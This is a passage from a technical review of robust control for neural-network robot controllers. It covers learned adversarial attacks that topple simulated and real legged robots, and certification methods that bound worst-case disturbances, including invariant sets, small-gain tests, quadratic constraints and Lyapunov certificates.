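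People did little better than the random tests. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, which controlled the pushes and part of the walking command. Three succeeded, taking between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. An attacker trained for the same task toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds, although it could change its output only five times a second and had no readings from the robot's joints.

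The harder target was a policy that had walked through caves and tunnels for the winning team in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Shi and colleagues allowed the attacker to alter three inputs:

| Input | Largest change |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed | 0.5 m/s in each direction, 0.5 rad/s when turning |
| Measured orientation of the body | 3° in roll, pitch and yaw |
| Force on the feet | 15 N |

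Within these limits, no attack on a single input made the robot fall, but every combination of two did. The policy would therefore have passed a test that varied only one disturbance at a time.

The attack on orientation and commands also worked on the physical robot. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance, and the experimenters stopped the test before it hit the ground. When they scaled the errors down to 2°, the robot kept walking in both simulation and reality. The second result is weaker, since it shows only that this particular attack fails at 2°.

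Forces are impossible to reproduce precisely on a real robot, so Shi and colleagues searched for the smallest harmful ones in simulation. They lowered the force limit step by step until the attacker could no longer make the robot fall. The smallest limit that still caused a fall varied with the terrain. It was higher for a policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons than for one trained without them, but the attacker could still make the robot fall under either policy.

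The choice of J also mattered. When Shi and colleagues reversed the walking reward, as in the state-adversarial approach, the attacker learned to make the robot walk badly without making it fall. Much of the reward depended on keeping the right speed, so the attacker could easily reduce the reward by disrupting the speed. The attack worked once they penalised the attacker for every step on which the robot stayed up and gave it extra rewards for tilting and shaking the robot. Other weights in J produced other failures, such as the body striking a front leg or a knee motor exceeding its torque limit. Each training run tends to settle on a single attack, so one search may reveal only one of several weaknesses.

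After Shi and colleagues retrained the DARPA policy on the attacks, a new attacker could not topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. A different attack might still work, as happened in an earlier experiment in the same paper. In that experiment, which used the simple policy, the first attacker could push the robot towards one side only. After the policy was retrained against that attacker, a new one that could push both ways toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing in the direction the first had never used.

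A similar attack also toppled a simulated robot whose controller planned its movements by optimisation, with no learned policy at all.

Work from 2025 has focused on which inputs to attack and when. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trains an attacker with a learned mask on a simulated ANYmal and tests it on flat ground, hills and a field of obstacles. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks ANYmal and another four-legged robot, Aliengo. The errors it finds fall mainly on the body's orientation and the front legs. They repeat in a regular rhythm, which may follow the robot's steps and resembles the resonance in the cart-pole attack. A gradient-based attack used for comparison spread its errors more evenly and put much of them on measurements that mattered less.

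*Keep on Going* (2025) extends the idea to humanoid robots. Its attacker alters measurements and motor commands together and learns when to do so. The paper argues that an attack spread evenly over time wastes effort on states from which the robot recovers easily.

### Whether such sequences occur in nature

These sequences may be too contrived to matter much for wind and ordinary sensor noise. The timing of gusts, for example, does not depend on the drone's swing. Shi and colleagues themselves say that the DARPA policy rarely fails in the field. This concern does not apply when someone is deliberately tampering with the sensors.

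The search can be restricted to more realistic disturbances by limiting how fast the push can change. In a linear loop, a limit such as |w[t] − w[t−1]| ≤ 0.2 adds only linear constraints, so a computer can still find the worst sequence exactly. With this limit, the overcorrecting drone's worst deviation drops from 10 to about 1.5, and the worst pushes alternate between 0.8 and 1. The gentle drone's worst deviation doesn't change, because it came from a steady push, which satisfies the limit.

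A filter can restrict the search to disturbances that are correlated over time. Suppose each new push is 80% of the previous one plus 20% of a value the attacker chooses freely between −1 and 1. The filter and the control loop together form one larger linear system, and the sign attack applies to it unchanged. The worst deviation is then 1.1 for the overcorrecting drone and still 10 for the gentle one.

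Ghai and colleagues let the wind in their test change only every quarter of a second, so it could oscillate at no more than 2 Hz. They chose this rate to fit measurements of wind pressure, in which fluctuations persist above 1 Hz but generally fade above 5 Hz. The limit makes the wind more realistic, but it leaves out some of the faster gusts that do occur.

Shi and colleagues found that an unrestricted attacker jumped back and forth between its largest positive and negative values, which real orientation errors seldom do, so they added a penalty that favours smooth attacks. For the DARPA policy, they also let each input change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds, so a swing from one extreme to the other took at least 0.4 seconds. The attacks still succeeded. The size of the orientation errors was also realistic. On flat indoor ground, the robot's own estimate of its orientation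 differed from motion-capture measurements by almost 3° at most.

Natural errors can also depend on what the robot is doing. Orientation estimates get worse on slippery ground and when something pushes the robot, which is when it most needs them. If hard footfalls disturb the estimate, the errors will follow the rhythm of the gait even though no one timed them. Random tests that draw each error independently leave out these correlations.

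Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of meeting such failures in operation is "non-negligible". Their measurements support the size of the errors they assumed, but do not show how often real errors would occur in the harmful order. A worst-case search cannot estimate that frequency, because it looks for the most damaging sequence regardless of its likelihood.

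## Proving that the state stays within fixed limits

An upper limit on the damage has to hold for every allowed sequence of disturbances. The usual way to prove one is to find a robust invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside, whatever allowed disturbances occur. If the drone doesn't touch the wall in any of those states, a drone that starts in the set never hits the wall.

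The condition on the set covers only one step. If the current state is in the set, the next state must also be in it for every disturbance of at most w̄. Because the condition applies again at each step, a state that starts in the set stays there, even if an attacker plans these disturbances a thousand steps ahead.

### The box argument

To bound the network's output, one has to know which measurements it will receive, but those depend on how the plant moves, which in turn depends on the network's output. To break this circle, one assumes that every measurement stays in a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each number. One then bounds the network's output over that box, computes how far the plant can move in response, and checks that the resulting measurements still lie in the box.

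Induction over time proves the assumption that every measurement lies in the box. The first measurement lies in the box because of where the drone starts. If all measurements up to some step lie in the box, the check shows that the next one does too.

A plant with one state shows the arithmetic:

x[t+1] = 1.1 · x[t] + u[t] + w[t].

Left alone, this plant is unstable, and its deviation grows by a tenth at every step. Suppose the network's output is u = −0.6 · x + r(x), where the remainder r is at most 0.05 in size as long as x is at most 1 in size. The closed loop is then

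x[t+1] = 0.5 · x[t] + r(x[t]) + w[t].

If |x| ≤ 1, the next state has magnitude at most 0.5 + 0.05 + w̄, which is at most 1 when w̄ ≤ 0.45. The box from −1 to 1 is therefore invariant under every sequence of pushes up to 0.45.

Splitting off the linear part −0.6 · x is essential here because it captures the fact that the network pushes back towards the target, which limits on the output alone leave out. Over the same box, the network's output lies between −0.65 and 0.65. A proof that used only those limits would have to allow for a push of 0.65 in the wrong direction, which gives a next state of 1.1 + 0.65 = 1.75 even without any disturbance.

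The proof can still understate the limit, because it uses only the size of the remainder and not its sign. If the remainder pushes away from the target near the edge of the box, 0.45 is the true limit, since a constant push of that size holds the state at 1. If the remainder pushes towards the target by 0.05 there, the loop can withstand 0.55, which is 0.1 more than the proof shows. This gap between what a method can prove and what is true is called conservatism.

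### The small-gain test

An older test from control theory describes the network by a single number, its gain γ, which is the largest ratio of output size to input size over the range considered. On each trip around the loop, the network multiplies a signal's size by at most γ, and the plant multiplies it by at most the plant's peak gain. If the product of these two gains is below 1, every trip shrinks the signal, and the sum over all trips stays finite.

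Let g_u be the plant's peak gain from command to measurement and g_w its peak gain from disturbance to measurement. The test requires

γ · g_u < 1 and g_w · w̄ / (1 − γ · g_u) ≤ ȳ,

where ȳ is the size of measurement up to which γ is valid. In the example, the linear part of the policy goes into the plant, which becomes x[t+1] = 0.5 · x[t] + r + w. Its impulse response is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so both peak gains are 2.

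Suppose the remainder rises with a slope of 0.3 near the target and levels off once it reaches 0.05. Its gain is then 0.3, the product γ · g_u is 0.6, and the second condition becomes 5 · w̄ ≤ 1. The test therefore certifies pushes only up to 0.2, less than half of what the box argument certifies for the same network.

The gain of 0.3 is exact, so a better estimate of it would not help. The ratio is highest very close to the target, where the remainder is tiny, but the test applies this highest ratio everywhere. At the edge of the box, it therefore allows for a remainder of 0.3 when the real one is 0.05.

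### Bound propagation inside the loop

For a real network, the box argument requires computing limits on the output over a whole box of inputs. The simplest form of bound propagation passes lower and upper limits through the layers one at a time. If a neuron computes 2a − 3b, with a and b each between −0.1 and 0.1, its value lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If the neuron then replaces negative values with zero, its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The next layer starts from those limits. Stronger versions pass linear functions of the input instead of numbers, which gives tighter limits.

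Wang and colleagues combined these tools with the peak gain in their cart-pole study. Their main theorem applies to a linear plant that starts at rest, with a separate block for modelling error. The block receives a signal α, such as the state and the command, and returns an error δ that enters the plant. The theorem asks for four limits, ȳ, ū, ᾱ and δ̄, that satisfy three conditions:

1. For every measurement within ȳ, the network's output is within ū.
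2. As long as α has stayed within ᾱ, the error δ is within δ̄.
3. If the disturbance, output and error stay within w̄, ū and δ̄, the plant keeps the measurement within ȳ and α within ᾱ.

The third condition sums the sizes of the plant's impulse responses. For the measurement it reads

g_w · w̄ + g_u · ū + g_δ · δ̄ ≤ ȳ,

where g_δ is the peak gain from the modelling error to the measurement. With several measurements, each has its own row of gains and its own limit. If all three conditions hold, the four signals stay within their limits for ever, and so does the state, within a limit computed from the same gains.

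In the example, suppose the plant's coefficient is known only to lie between 1.05 and 1.15. The error is then at most 0.05 for states within the box. The condition becomes 2 · (w̄ + 0.05 + 0.05) ≤ 1, which lowers the certified push from 0.45 to 0.40.

The same method covers measurement errors, which have two effects. If the position reading is wrong by up to ē, the error changes the command by up to 0.6 · ē through the linear part and uses up part of the range over which the limit on the remainder holds. The state stays within 2 · (0.6 · ē + 0.05), and the reading stays within that bound plus ē. To keep the reading below 1, ē can be at most about 0.41, and the true state then never exceeds about 0.59.

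For an unstable plant, the impulse response grows without bound, so its sum is infinite. Wang and colleagues therefore split the policy into a matrix K and a remainder, as in their sign attack, and apply the theorem to the stabilised plant and the remainder. Any K that stabilises the plant gives a valid proof, and a poor choice only makes the remainder larger. Finding a stabilising K can be hard when the policy sees only part of the state. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* works in the opposite order. Its method fixes in advance how far the network may depart from a known controller, builds that allowance into the controller's design, and then trains the network to stay within it.

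The theorem does not say how to find the four limits. Wang and colleagues search for them with a loop that starts from a box of size zero:

1. Bound the remainder and the modelling error over the current box.
2. Compute how large the measurement and α can become.
3. If the state, measurement or command could exceed the user's limits, stop without a certificate.
4. If the results fit inside the current box, stop with a certificate.
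5. Otherwise, make the box slightly larger than the results and repeat, up to 200 times.

For pushes of up to 0.3 in the example, the first pass gives 2 · 0.3 = 0.6. Over a box of that size the remainder can reach 0.05, so the second pass gives 0.7. The third pass gives 0.7 again, and the search ends with a proof that the state never exceeds 0.7. The small-gain test fails for pushes of this size. If the search stops without a certificate, the loop may still be safe, because the bounds may have been too loose.

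Wang and colleagues prove that four suitable limits exist whenever the older small-gain test succeeds, so their theorem covers every case that test covers. In practice, the verifier must also be able to find bounds at least as tight as those the gain implies.

### The cart-pole certificates

In the cart-pole study, the largest error in measuring the pole angle that the small-gain test could certify was 0.014°. With the true angle limited to 0.7°, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues certified errors of up to about 0.07°, 5.3 times as large. Allowing the pole to lean further did not help the small-gain test, because its conditions fail for errors above 0.014° whatever the limit.

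The comparison gave the older test an advantage. Wang and colleagues knew of no tight way to compute the gain of the remainder, so they estimated it by sampling, which can miss the highest ratio and underestimate the gain. With a proper upper bound, the older test would have certified at most one unit, and the result based on sampling is not a certificate.

At an error of five units, the attack on the same loop moved the pole by 0.44°, and the certificate rules out any movement beyond 0.70°. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.44° and 0.70°.

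This first experiment used linear equations for the cart and pole and made no allowance for modelling error. The proof covers only those equations, not the nonlinear simulator in which the policy was trained, although the two differ very little at angles below one degree.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted the plant model to data from the nonlinear simulator. Each run lasted 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, with random commands. After 100 runs, or one minute of motion in total, the certified region was very close to the one for the true linear equations. More data reduce the estimated modelling error, but not the error from treating a nonlinear plant as linear. This linearization error matters little for a pole that leans by half a degree, but the analysis of a drone that tilts by 40° would need to allow for it separately.

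The third result certifies a cart-pole policy whose output jumps between fixed levels. The one-state example shows why the box argument can handle such a policy. Suppose the network's output is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Rounding adds at most 0.05 to the remainder, so the box argument still certifies pushes of up to 0.40. The small-gain test certifies nothing, because it requires the product of the remainder's gain and the plant's peak gain to be below 1. When x is small enough, the rounded command is exactly zero, so the remainder cancels the whole linear part. Its gain is therefore at least 0.6, which makes the product at least 1.2.

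The failure reflects a real property of the loop. When the command is zero, the deviation grows by a tenth per step until it is large enough to trigger a correction, so the state never settles at the target. The box certificate allows this because it guarantees only that the state stays within limits. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters little, since even a stable loop keeps moving under a disturbance that never stops.

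### Sets that are not boxes

Often, no controller can keep the state of a moving object inside a box in the state space. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, give a simple example with two states, position and velocity, and a controller that sets the force. If the box limits both states to between −1 and 1, an object in the corner where both equal 1 is at its position limit and still moving outwards. No force can change its velocity instantly, so the object leaves the box under every possible controller.

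The cart and pole have the same difficulty, yet Wang and colleagues obtain limits for them. Their theorem covers the plant's whole response from rest, and a plant that starts at rest may never reach the bad corner. However, the certificate doesn't cover a start from an arbitrary point in the box.

Harapanahalli and Coogan instead cut the corners off. If the sum of position and velocity must also lie between −1 and 1, an object at position 1 must be standing still or moving back. With the command u = −2 · position − 3 · velocity, the motion everywhere on the boundary points inwards or along the edge, so the six-sided set is invariant. Their method checks each side of such a set with interval bounds on the plant and linear bounds on the network, and trains the network until the check succeeds.

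The check is fast enough to handle large systems. The largest test was a platoon of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables, and training a network with a certified set took about 17 minutes after eight minutes of preparation. On a three-state model of a Segway, Harapanahalli and Coogan's method took 150 seconds in total, compared with 2,758 seconds for an earlier method that samples the boundary of the set. But their certified set had only about a hundredth of the volume of the earlier method's set, so it covers far fewer starting states.

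The theorem allows for outside forces, but neither test includes one like wind, which acts whatever the controller does. In the platoon test, each vehicle's acceleration can differ from the commanded value by up to 10%, so the disturbance is zero when the command is zero. In the Segway test, the physical parameters vary by 2%.

An engineer can also keep the box and change the coordinates. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses linear transformations and obtains a family of nested boxes that shrink towards a smaller set. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) trains an invertible neural network to bend the state space so that a fixed box in the new coordinates looks invariant. It then uses the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN to try to prove that one full step of the loop, treated as a single function, maps the box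 into itself. If the proof succeeds, the inverse transformation gives a curved invariant set in the original coordinates.

Song and colleagues designed their method for cases where a vendor hands a finished controller to an authority and nobody may retrain it. The method found an invariant set for each of the 45 systems they tested. A rival method, which they had to adapt because it normally adjusts the controller as well, found none. Their definition of an invariant set excludes disturbances, so these certificates apply only to the undisturbed loop.

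### Quadratic constraints

The other main route describes the network by inequalities that tie its output to its input. In the example, a remainder with a gain of 0.3 means that for positive x the command lies between −0.9 · x and −0.3 · x. A single quadratic inequality expresses this for both signs of x:

(u + 0.9 · x) · (−0.3 · x − u) ≥ 0.

The inequality already accounts for the network pushing the state back toward the target, so no linear part has to be split off by hand. Without disturbances, the next state lies between 0.2 · x and 0.8 · x, which proves that the state converges to the target. The limit of 0.05 on the remainder could not prove this, since a constant remainder of that size would leave the state 0.1 away. Under a lasting push, however, the inequality gives no better guarantee than the gain, because 0.8 + w̄ ≤ 1 again certifies only pushes of up to 0.2.

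In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) write one such inequality for every neuron. Their networks use the function tanh, an S-shaped curve that lies between the horizontal axis and a line of slope 1. If a neuron's input v stays between -1 and 1, the curve lies between lines of slope 0.76 and 1, which are much tighter bounds. If v stays between -0.1 and 0.1, the lower slope is 0.997 and the neuron is almost linear.

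These tighter limits hold only while the neurons' inputs stay in range, so the argument is circular again. Yin and colleagues look for an ellipsoid of states, defined by xᵀPx ≤ 1 for a matrix P, that meets two conditions. The first keeps the first layer's inputs within the assumed range for every state in the ellipsoid, and bound propagation extends this to the later layers. The second makes the energy-like quantity xᵀPx fall at every step for every network that satisfies the inequalities. A state that starts in the ellipsoid therefore stays there, and the neurons' inputs stay in the assumed range.

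Finding P is a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues. Such problems are convex, so a solver can find the global optimum rather than just a local one. The solver chooses P together with a non-negative weight for each neuron's inequality. Assuming a wider range for the neurons permits a larger ellipsoid but loosens the inequalities, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a series of ranges and keeping the best.

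Integral quadratic constraints, which are inequalities that accumulate over time, can describe delays, motor limits and unmodelled dynamics in the same framework. In tests on a pendulum balanced upright, one such constraint covers the difference between the angle and its sine for angles up to about 42°, so the certificate holds for the nonlinear pendulum. For a car at 28 m/s, another covers an unknown steering error with a gain of up to 0.1. Adding a constraint on how steeply each neuron's output can change from one step to the next enlarged the car's certified ellipsoid to roughly 1.9 times its volume, judging from the determinants that Yin and colleagues report. This added constraint also introduces one more state variable per neuron into the computation.

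These results do not account for external disturbances. The car's network was trained on randomly curving roads with radii as small as 200 metres, but the analysis covers only a straight road, with the curvature set to zero. Wang and colleagues note that earlier analyses that applied integral quadratic constraints to neural policies assumed disturbances of finite total energy, so they do not cover persistent perturbations. *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification* (2023) analyses a network with memory under both external disturbances and uncertain vehicle dynamics.

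| Certificate | Property | Model | Disturbance set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | State stays in a curved set | Closed loop with a finished controller | None |
| Harapanahalli and Coogan, platoon | Positions, speeds and their sums stay within limits | Nonlinear equations for up to 28 vehicles | Acceleration up to 10% off the command |
| Yin and colleagues, car | State stays in an ellipsoid and converges | Linear car model with a steering limit | Steering error with gain up to 0.1, straight road |

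All three guarantees have no time limit and are certain for the stated model.

Network size is the main practical obstacle to using quadratic constraints. Wang, Seiler and colleagues explain that the matrices in the semidefinite program typically grow with the total number of neurons, so memory and computing time rise quickly for deep and wide networks. Replacing the whole network with one gain, as in the small-gain test, avoids this growth but discards the link between the network's response and the plant's motion.

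### Disturbances the controller can see coming

All these proofs assume that the controller detects a disturbance only through its effects. This assumption is too pessimistic for driving. A bend in the road pushes a car out of its lane much as wind pushes a drone off its target, but a camera can detect the bend in advance, which control engineers call preview.

In *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control*, Liu and Ozay (2021) use controlled invariant sets to measure how much preview information helps. In such a set, every state has at least one command that keeps the next state in the set under every allowed disturbance. The definition assumes the best possible controller, so it shows the most that any network could achieve. One way to compute the largest such set is to start with all safe states and repeatedly remove those from which a disturbance could force the plant out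 of the remaining set.

The earlier plant, x[t+1] = 1.1 · x + u + w, has commands of up to 0.6 and pushes of up to 0.5. If the safe range is from −2 to 2, the removal procedure shrinks the limits to ±1.91, then ±1.83, and so on towards ±1. At x = 1, the strongest command exactly balances the strongest push: 1.1 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1. The procedure never reaches ±1, and stopping early leaves states that repeated strong pushes could still drive out of the safe range.

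Now let the controller know the next five pushes, w₁ to w₅, and let the safe range be wide. Liu and Ozay's formula gives the condition

|x + w₁/1.1 + w₂/1.1² + … + w₅/1.1⁵| ≤ 2.9.

If the next five pushes are zero, the plant is safe at a distance of up to 2.9, because the controller has time to bring it back to 1 before a nonzero push can arrive. If all five are as strong as possible and point outwards, the limit is 1, the same as without preview. Preview therefore helps this plant only when it shows that the worst sequence is not coming. In another of Liu and Ozay's examples, the pushes can be five times as strong as the commands, and no set of safe states exists, however long the preview.

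Preview can make more difference when commands take effect late. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) computes the largest set for a car whose steering responds after ten steps. Without preview the set is empty, so no controller could guarantee to keep the car in its lane, and every lane-keeping network would fail a strict worst-case analysis. With eight steps of preview the set is nonempty, and computing it took about four minutes.

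Road preview also allows a fairer test of a neural lane-keeping controller. A verifier takes the state and the visible stretch of road as inputs, and searches for a combination in which the network's command would let the car leave the controlled invariant set. Without preview, the search can raise false alarms, because it counts a command as unsafe if it fails to prepare for bends that the camera shows are not there. Adding preview still leaves real counterexamples for the search to find, even in networks that match a conventional predictive controller in ordinary driving.

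Preview depends on a sensor that measures the disturbance before it acts. Few small drones can measure a gust before it reaches them, and tampering with position readings comes without warning, so proofs for these cases must still allow for the worst disturbance at every step.

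## Lyapunov and dissipation certificates under disturbance

A robust invariant set keeps a drone within limits, but it doesn't show that a drone at the edge of the set ever returns to its target. A Lyapunov function can prove that. It assigns each state x a number V(x), much like an energy, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the closed loop lowers this number by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step,

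V(x[t+1]) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x[t]),

then V shrinks towards zero and the drone settles at its target. The policy never uses V, which exists only for the proof.

The distance from the target usually can't serve as V. A drone that passes over its target at 1 m/s gets further away at first, however well the policy brakes. Let p be the drone's position in metres and s its speed in metres per second, and let the policy command an acceleration of −2p − 3s every 0.1 seconds. A function that works for this loop is

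V = (2p + s)² + (p + s)²,

because each step multiplies the first bracket by 0.9 and the second by 0.8. V therefore falls by at least 19% per step. The drone drifts 27 cm away from the target before it turns back, but V falls all the while, from 2 to 1.45 to 1.07 in the first two steps.

### Settling into a region

A disturbance that never stops rules out settling at a point. V is zero at the target, so any gust that moves the drone from there must raise it. A proof can still establish a weaker inequality, with an allowance v for the disturbance:

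V(x[t+1]) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x[t]) + v.

Subtracting v/κ from both sides gives

V(x[t+1]) − v/κ ≤ (1 − κ) · ( V(x[t]) − v/κ ).

Any excess of V over v/κ therefore shrinks by the fraction κ at every step, and V ends up no higher than v/κ. With κ = 0.1 and v = 0.05, that limit is 0.5. A drone that starts at V = 2 has an excess of 1.5, which falls below 0.1 after 26 steps. A drone that starts with V below 0.5 stays below it, because 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.05 is again 0.5.

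The example above produces exactly these numbers if gusts can accelerate the drone by up to 0.5 m/s². For any two numbers, (a + b)² is at most (10/9) · a² + 10 · b². Applying this to both brackets gives

V(x[t+1]) ≤ 0.9 · V(x[t]) + 0.2 · w[t]²,

and 0.2 · 0.5² is 0.05. Whenever V is at most 0.5, the drone is within a metre of its target.

This limit is correct but loose. The L1 norm of the loop shows that the worst gusts push constantly in one direction and hold the drone only 25 cm away. The limit is loose because of the choice of V. The set where V is at most 0.5 includes the state of being a metre away and flying back at 1.5 m/s, which gusts of this size could never produce from rest.

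Li and colleagues give a theorem of this kind for nonlinear loops in their tutorial on the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN. Their allowance is a function ψ(w) of the disturbance, like 0.2 · w² here, and v is its largest allowed value. The inequality has to hold only in the region of a chosen box where V(x) ≤ ρ. If every step from this region also ends in the box, and v/κ ≤ ρ, then a state that starts in the region never leaves it.

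The last requirement prevents the disturbance from pushing the state out of the region where the inequality holds. If the inequality in the example held only up to ρ = 0.4, one step could take V from 0.4 to 0.41, after which the proof would no longer apply.

Because ψ shrinks with the disturbance, the same proof also covers weaker gusts. If the gusts reach only 0.25 m/s², V ends up below 0.125 and the drone ends up within half a metre of its target. If the gusts stop completely, the drone settles at its target.

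### Checking the condition by computer

For a neural network, nobody can verify such an inequality by hand. V is often a second network, trained together with the policy. The usual approach is to move everything to one side, which gives a single function of state and disturbance:

F(x, w) = (1 − κ) · V(x) + ψ(w) − V(next state).

The condition holds if F is never negative. Evaluating F means computing the policy, then the physics, then V. Bound propagation can go through the same steps to compute a guaranteed lower bound on F over a whole box of states and disturbances. If that bound is zero or more, the condition is proved for the box. If it is negative, F may still be nonnegative throughout the box, since the bound may be too low, so the computer splits the box in two and tries again on each half.

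The one-state loop x[t+1] = 0.5 · x + w shows how this works. Let the pushes be at most 0.15, and take V = x², κ = 0.1 and a constant allowance of 0.05. The function to check is

F = 0.9 · x² + 0.05 − (0.5 · x + w)².

For x between −1 and 1, the first term can be as small as 0, and the last square can be as large as 0.65², or about 0.42. Simple interval bounds therefore give F ≥ −0.37, which is inconclusive. This bound is loose because it combines the smallest first term, at x = 0, with the largest last term, at x = 1.

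Smaller boxes include fewer of these impossible combinations. For x between 0.75 and 1, the lower limit is +0.13, so this piece needs no further splitting. Repeated halving proves the condition over the whole range with 18 pieces. The narrowest are a sixteenth wide and lie near the points where the condition holds by the smallest margin.

If the allowance were only 0.03, the condition would fail at x = 0.115 and w = 0.15, where the next V is 0.043 and exceeds the permitted 0.042. Splitting the box could not then produce a proof. Alpha-beta-CROWN therefore first searches for such counterexamples, following the gradient of F from many starting points towards lower values. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole box before splitting it, usually along the direction in which the computed lower bound varies most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. If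 time runs out before the tool finds a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown".

The program uses tighter limits than those in the example. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, replaces negative inputs with zero. If its input v lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between zero and the line 0.75 · (v + 1). Lines like these preserve part of the link between input and output, whereas plain intervals discard it. If a split separates the positive inputs from the negative ones, the neuron is linear on each side, so its limits are exact.

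The verifier accepts only box-shaped inputs, but the region where V(x) ≤ ρ generally has curved edges. Requiring the decrease over a whole box around that region would often fail, because the box has corners from which the policy can't recover. Li and colleagues therefore require that, at each point of the box, either the inequality holds and the next state stays in the box, or V(x) is above ρ, or the disturbance is larger than allowed. The verifier can discard a piece of the box as soon as it proves any one of the three.

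### Dissipation inequalities

A dissipation inequality compares the change in V with what the disturbance puts into the system. In the version that Junnarkar and colleagues test, it reads

V(x[t+1]) − V(x[t]) ≤ γ² · |w[t]|² − |e[t]|²,

where e is the output that matters, such as the error in angle and speed. V now plays the part of stored energy, and control engineers call it a storage function. The right-hand side is the supply rate. When the inequality is added up over many steps, the intermediate values of V cancel. Since V is never negative, this leaves

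sum of |e[t]|² ≤ γ² · (sum of |w[t]|²) + V(x[0]).

This is an energy gain of at most γ, with an allowance for the starting state. An energy gain sets no useful limit on a single step, so Junnarkar and colleagues prove a second condition. From every state with V ≤ ρ, every allowed disturbance must lead to a state with V ≤ ρ. This makes the region a robust invariant set. They check the dissipation inequality only inside the region, so invariance also ensures that the inequality applies at every later step.

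The test case is a pendulum, 0.5 m long with a mass of 0.15 kg, that a motor has to balance upright. The motor's torque limit is 0.75 N·m, just enough to hold the pendulum horizontal. A disturbance torque of up to 0.075 N·m can act in either direction, and when it opposes the motor at full strength, the motor can no longer hold the pendulum horizontal. The policy is a small network with eight neurons and two memory states, so the closed loop has four states, including the pendulum's two.

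Junnarkar and colleagues compare four ways of certifying this loop. The areas below are in units of angle times rotation rate.

| Method | Certified area (rad · rad/s) | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints, original policy and V | 0.16 | 2 seconds |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, original policy and V | 8.2 | 9 minutes |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, trained V | 10.8 | 36 minutes |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, trained policy and V | 12.5 | 32 minutes |

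Most of the improvement appears in the second row, where the policy and V are unchanged. The certified area grows 51-fold because the verifier uses the actual sine function and torque limit. Quadratic constraints replace each of these with a family of functions, and the proof must hold for every member, so the first certificate badly underestimated the original policy. Training both the policy and V adds another 52%.

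A better verifier would add little to the certified region for the trained pair. A search found no counterexamples in a region of area 13.1, only slightly larger than the certified area of 12.5. A different V might still certify a larger region.

The areas include every combination of angle and rotation rate that the certificate covers for at least one setting of the policy's memory, so the certified region may be smaller when the policy starts with its memory at zero. The proof also applies to a model that moves in steps of 0.01 seconds and approximates the motion within each step.

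Junnarkar and colleagues prove a gain limit of γ = 100, which is very weak. A constant disturbance of 0.075 N·m has an RMS value of 0.075, so in the long run the gain limit allows an RMS error of 7.5, with the angle in radians and the rotation rate in radians per second combined. A full turn is only 6.3 radians, so the gain limit alone wouldn't rule out the pendulum falling over, and the guarantee that it stays up comes from the invariant region.

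The gain limit is more informative about disturbances that fade. If the disturbance has finite total energy, so does the error, and the pendulum must return to rest in the upright position. The experimenters chose the upper limit of 100 beforehand, and the loop's true gain may be far lower.

A second experiment has no outside torque, but the torque that reaches the pendulum can differ from the command by up to 25%. The certified areas are 0.80, 6.0, 7.1 and 8.1 for the same four methods, and the slowest run took almost two hours. The supply rate is zero here, so V must never rise. Such a strict condition is possible because this error, unlike wind, disappears when the command is zero.

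### How the cost grows with the number of states

The pendulum loop has four states including the policy's memory, whereas a drone model often has twelve. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, measured how the effort grows across six simulated systems with two to eight states. They train a policy and V together, then prove that the state enters a region around the target and stays there. V has to decrease whatever the disturbance, but only outside a small ball around the target. The final region can be somewhat larger than the ball because it has to be a set of the form V ≤ constant that contains the ball.

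Their models use continuous time, so the condition concerns the rate at which V changes. The disturbance d is simply added to the motion through a matrix G, and its size is at most ε. The fastest it can raise V is

|∇V · G| · ε,

where ∇V is the slope of V. This formula gives the worst push at each state directly, so the computer has to search only over states. In the tutorial's method, every component of the disturbance adds a dimension to the box.

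| System | States | Disturbance limit | Certified share of the state box | Time for the decrease check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.1 N·m, plus friction | 72% | 0.7 seconds |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 0.1 rad/s in turning rate | 62% | 1.9 seconds |
| Abstract test system | 3 | 0.1 | 40% | 1.3 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Friction, about 0.01 m/s² | 5.4% | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.003 m/s² sideways | Not given | 8.4 minutes |
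| Robot arm | 8 | 0.025 N at the tip | Not given | 9.5 hours |

The times are for the smallest V networks, on one desktop graphics processor. The check took 38 times as long with six states as with four, and 68 times as long with eight as with six. The systems also differ in other ways that affect the time, since the two-state unicycle took longer to check than the three-state system.

The certified shares fall partly because a round region fills less of a cube as the number of dimensions grows. Even a ball that touches every side fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 31% in four and 1.6% in eight. The pendulum's 72% is therefore close to the 79% a round region could achieve, while the cart-pole's 5.4% is well short of 31%. A standard linear controller had a certified share of only 0.19% on the cart-pole.

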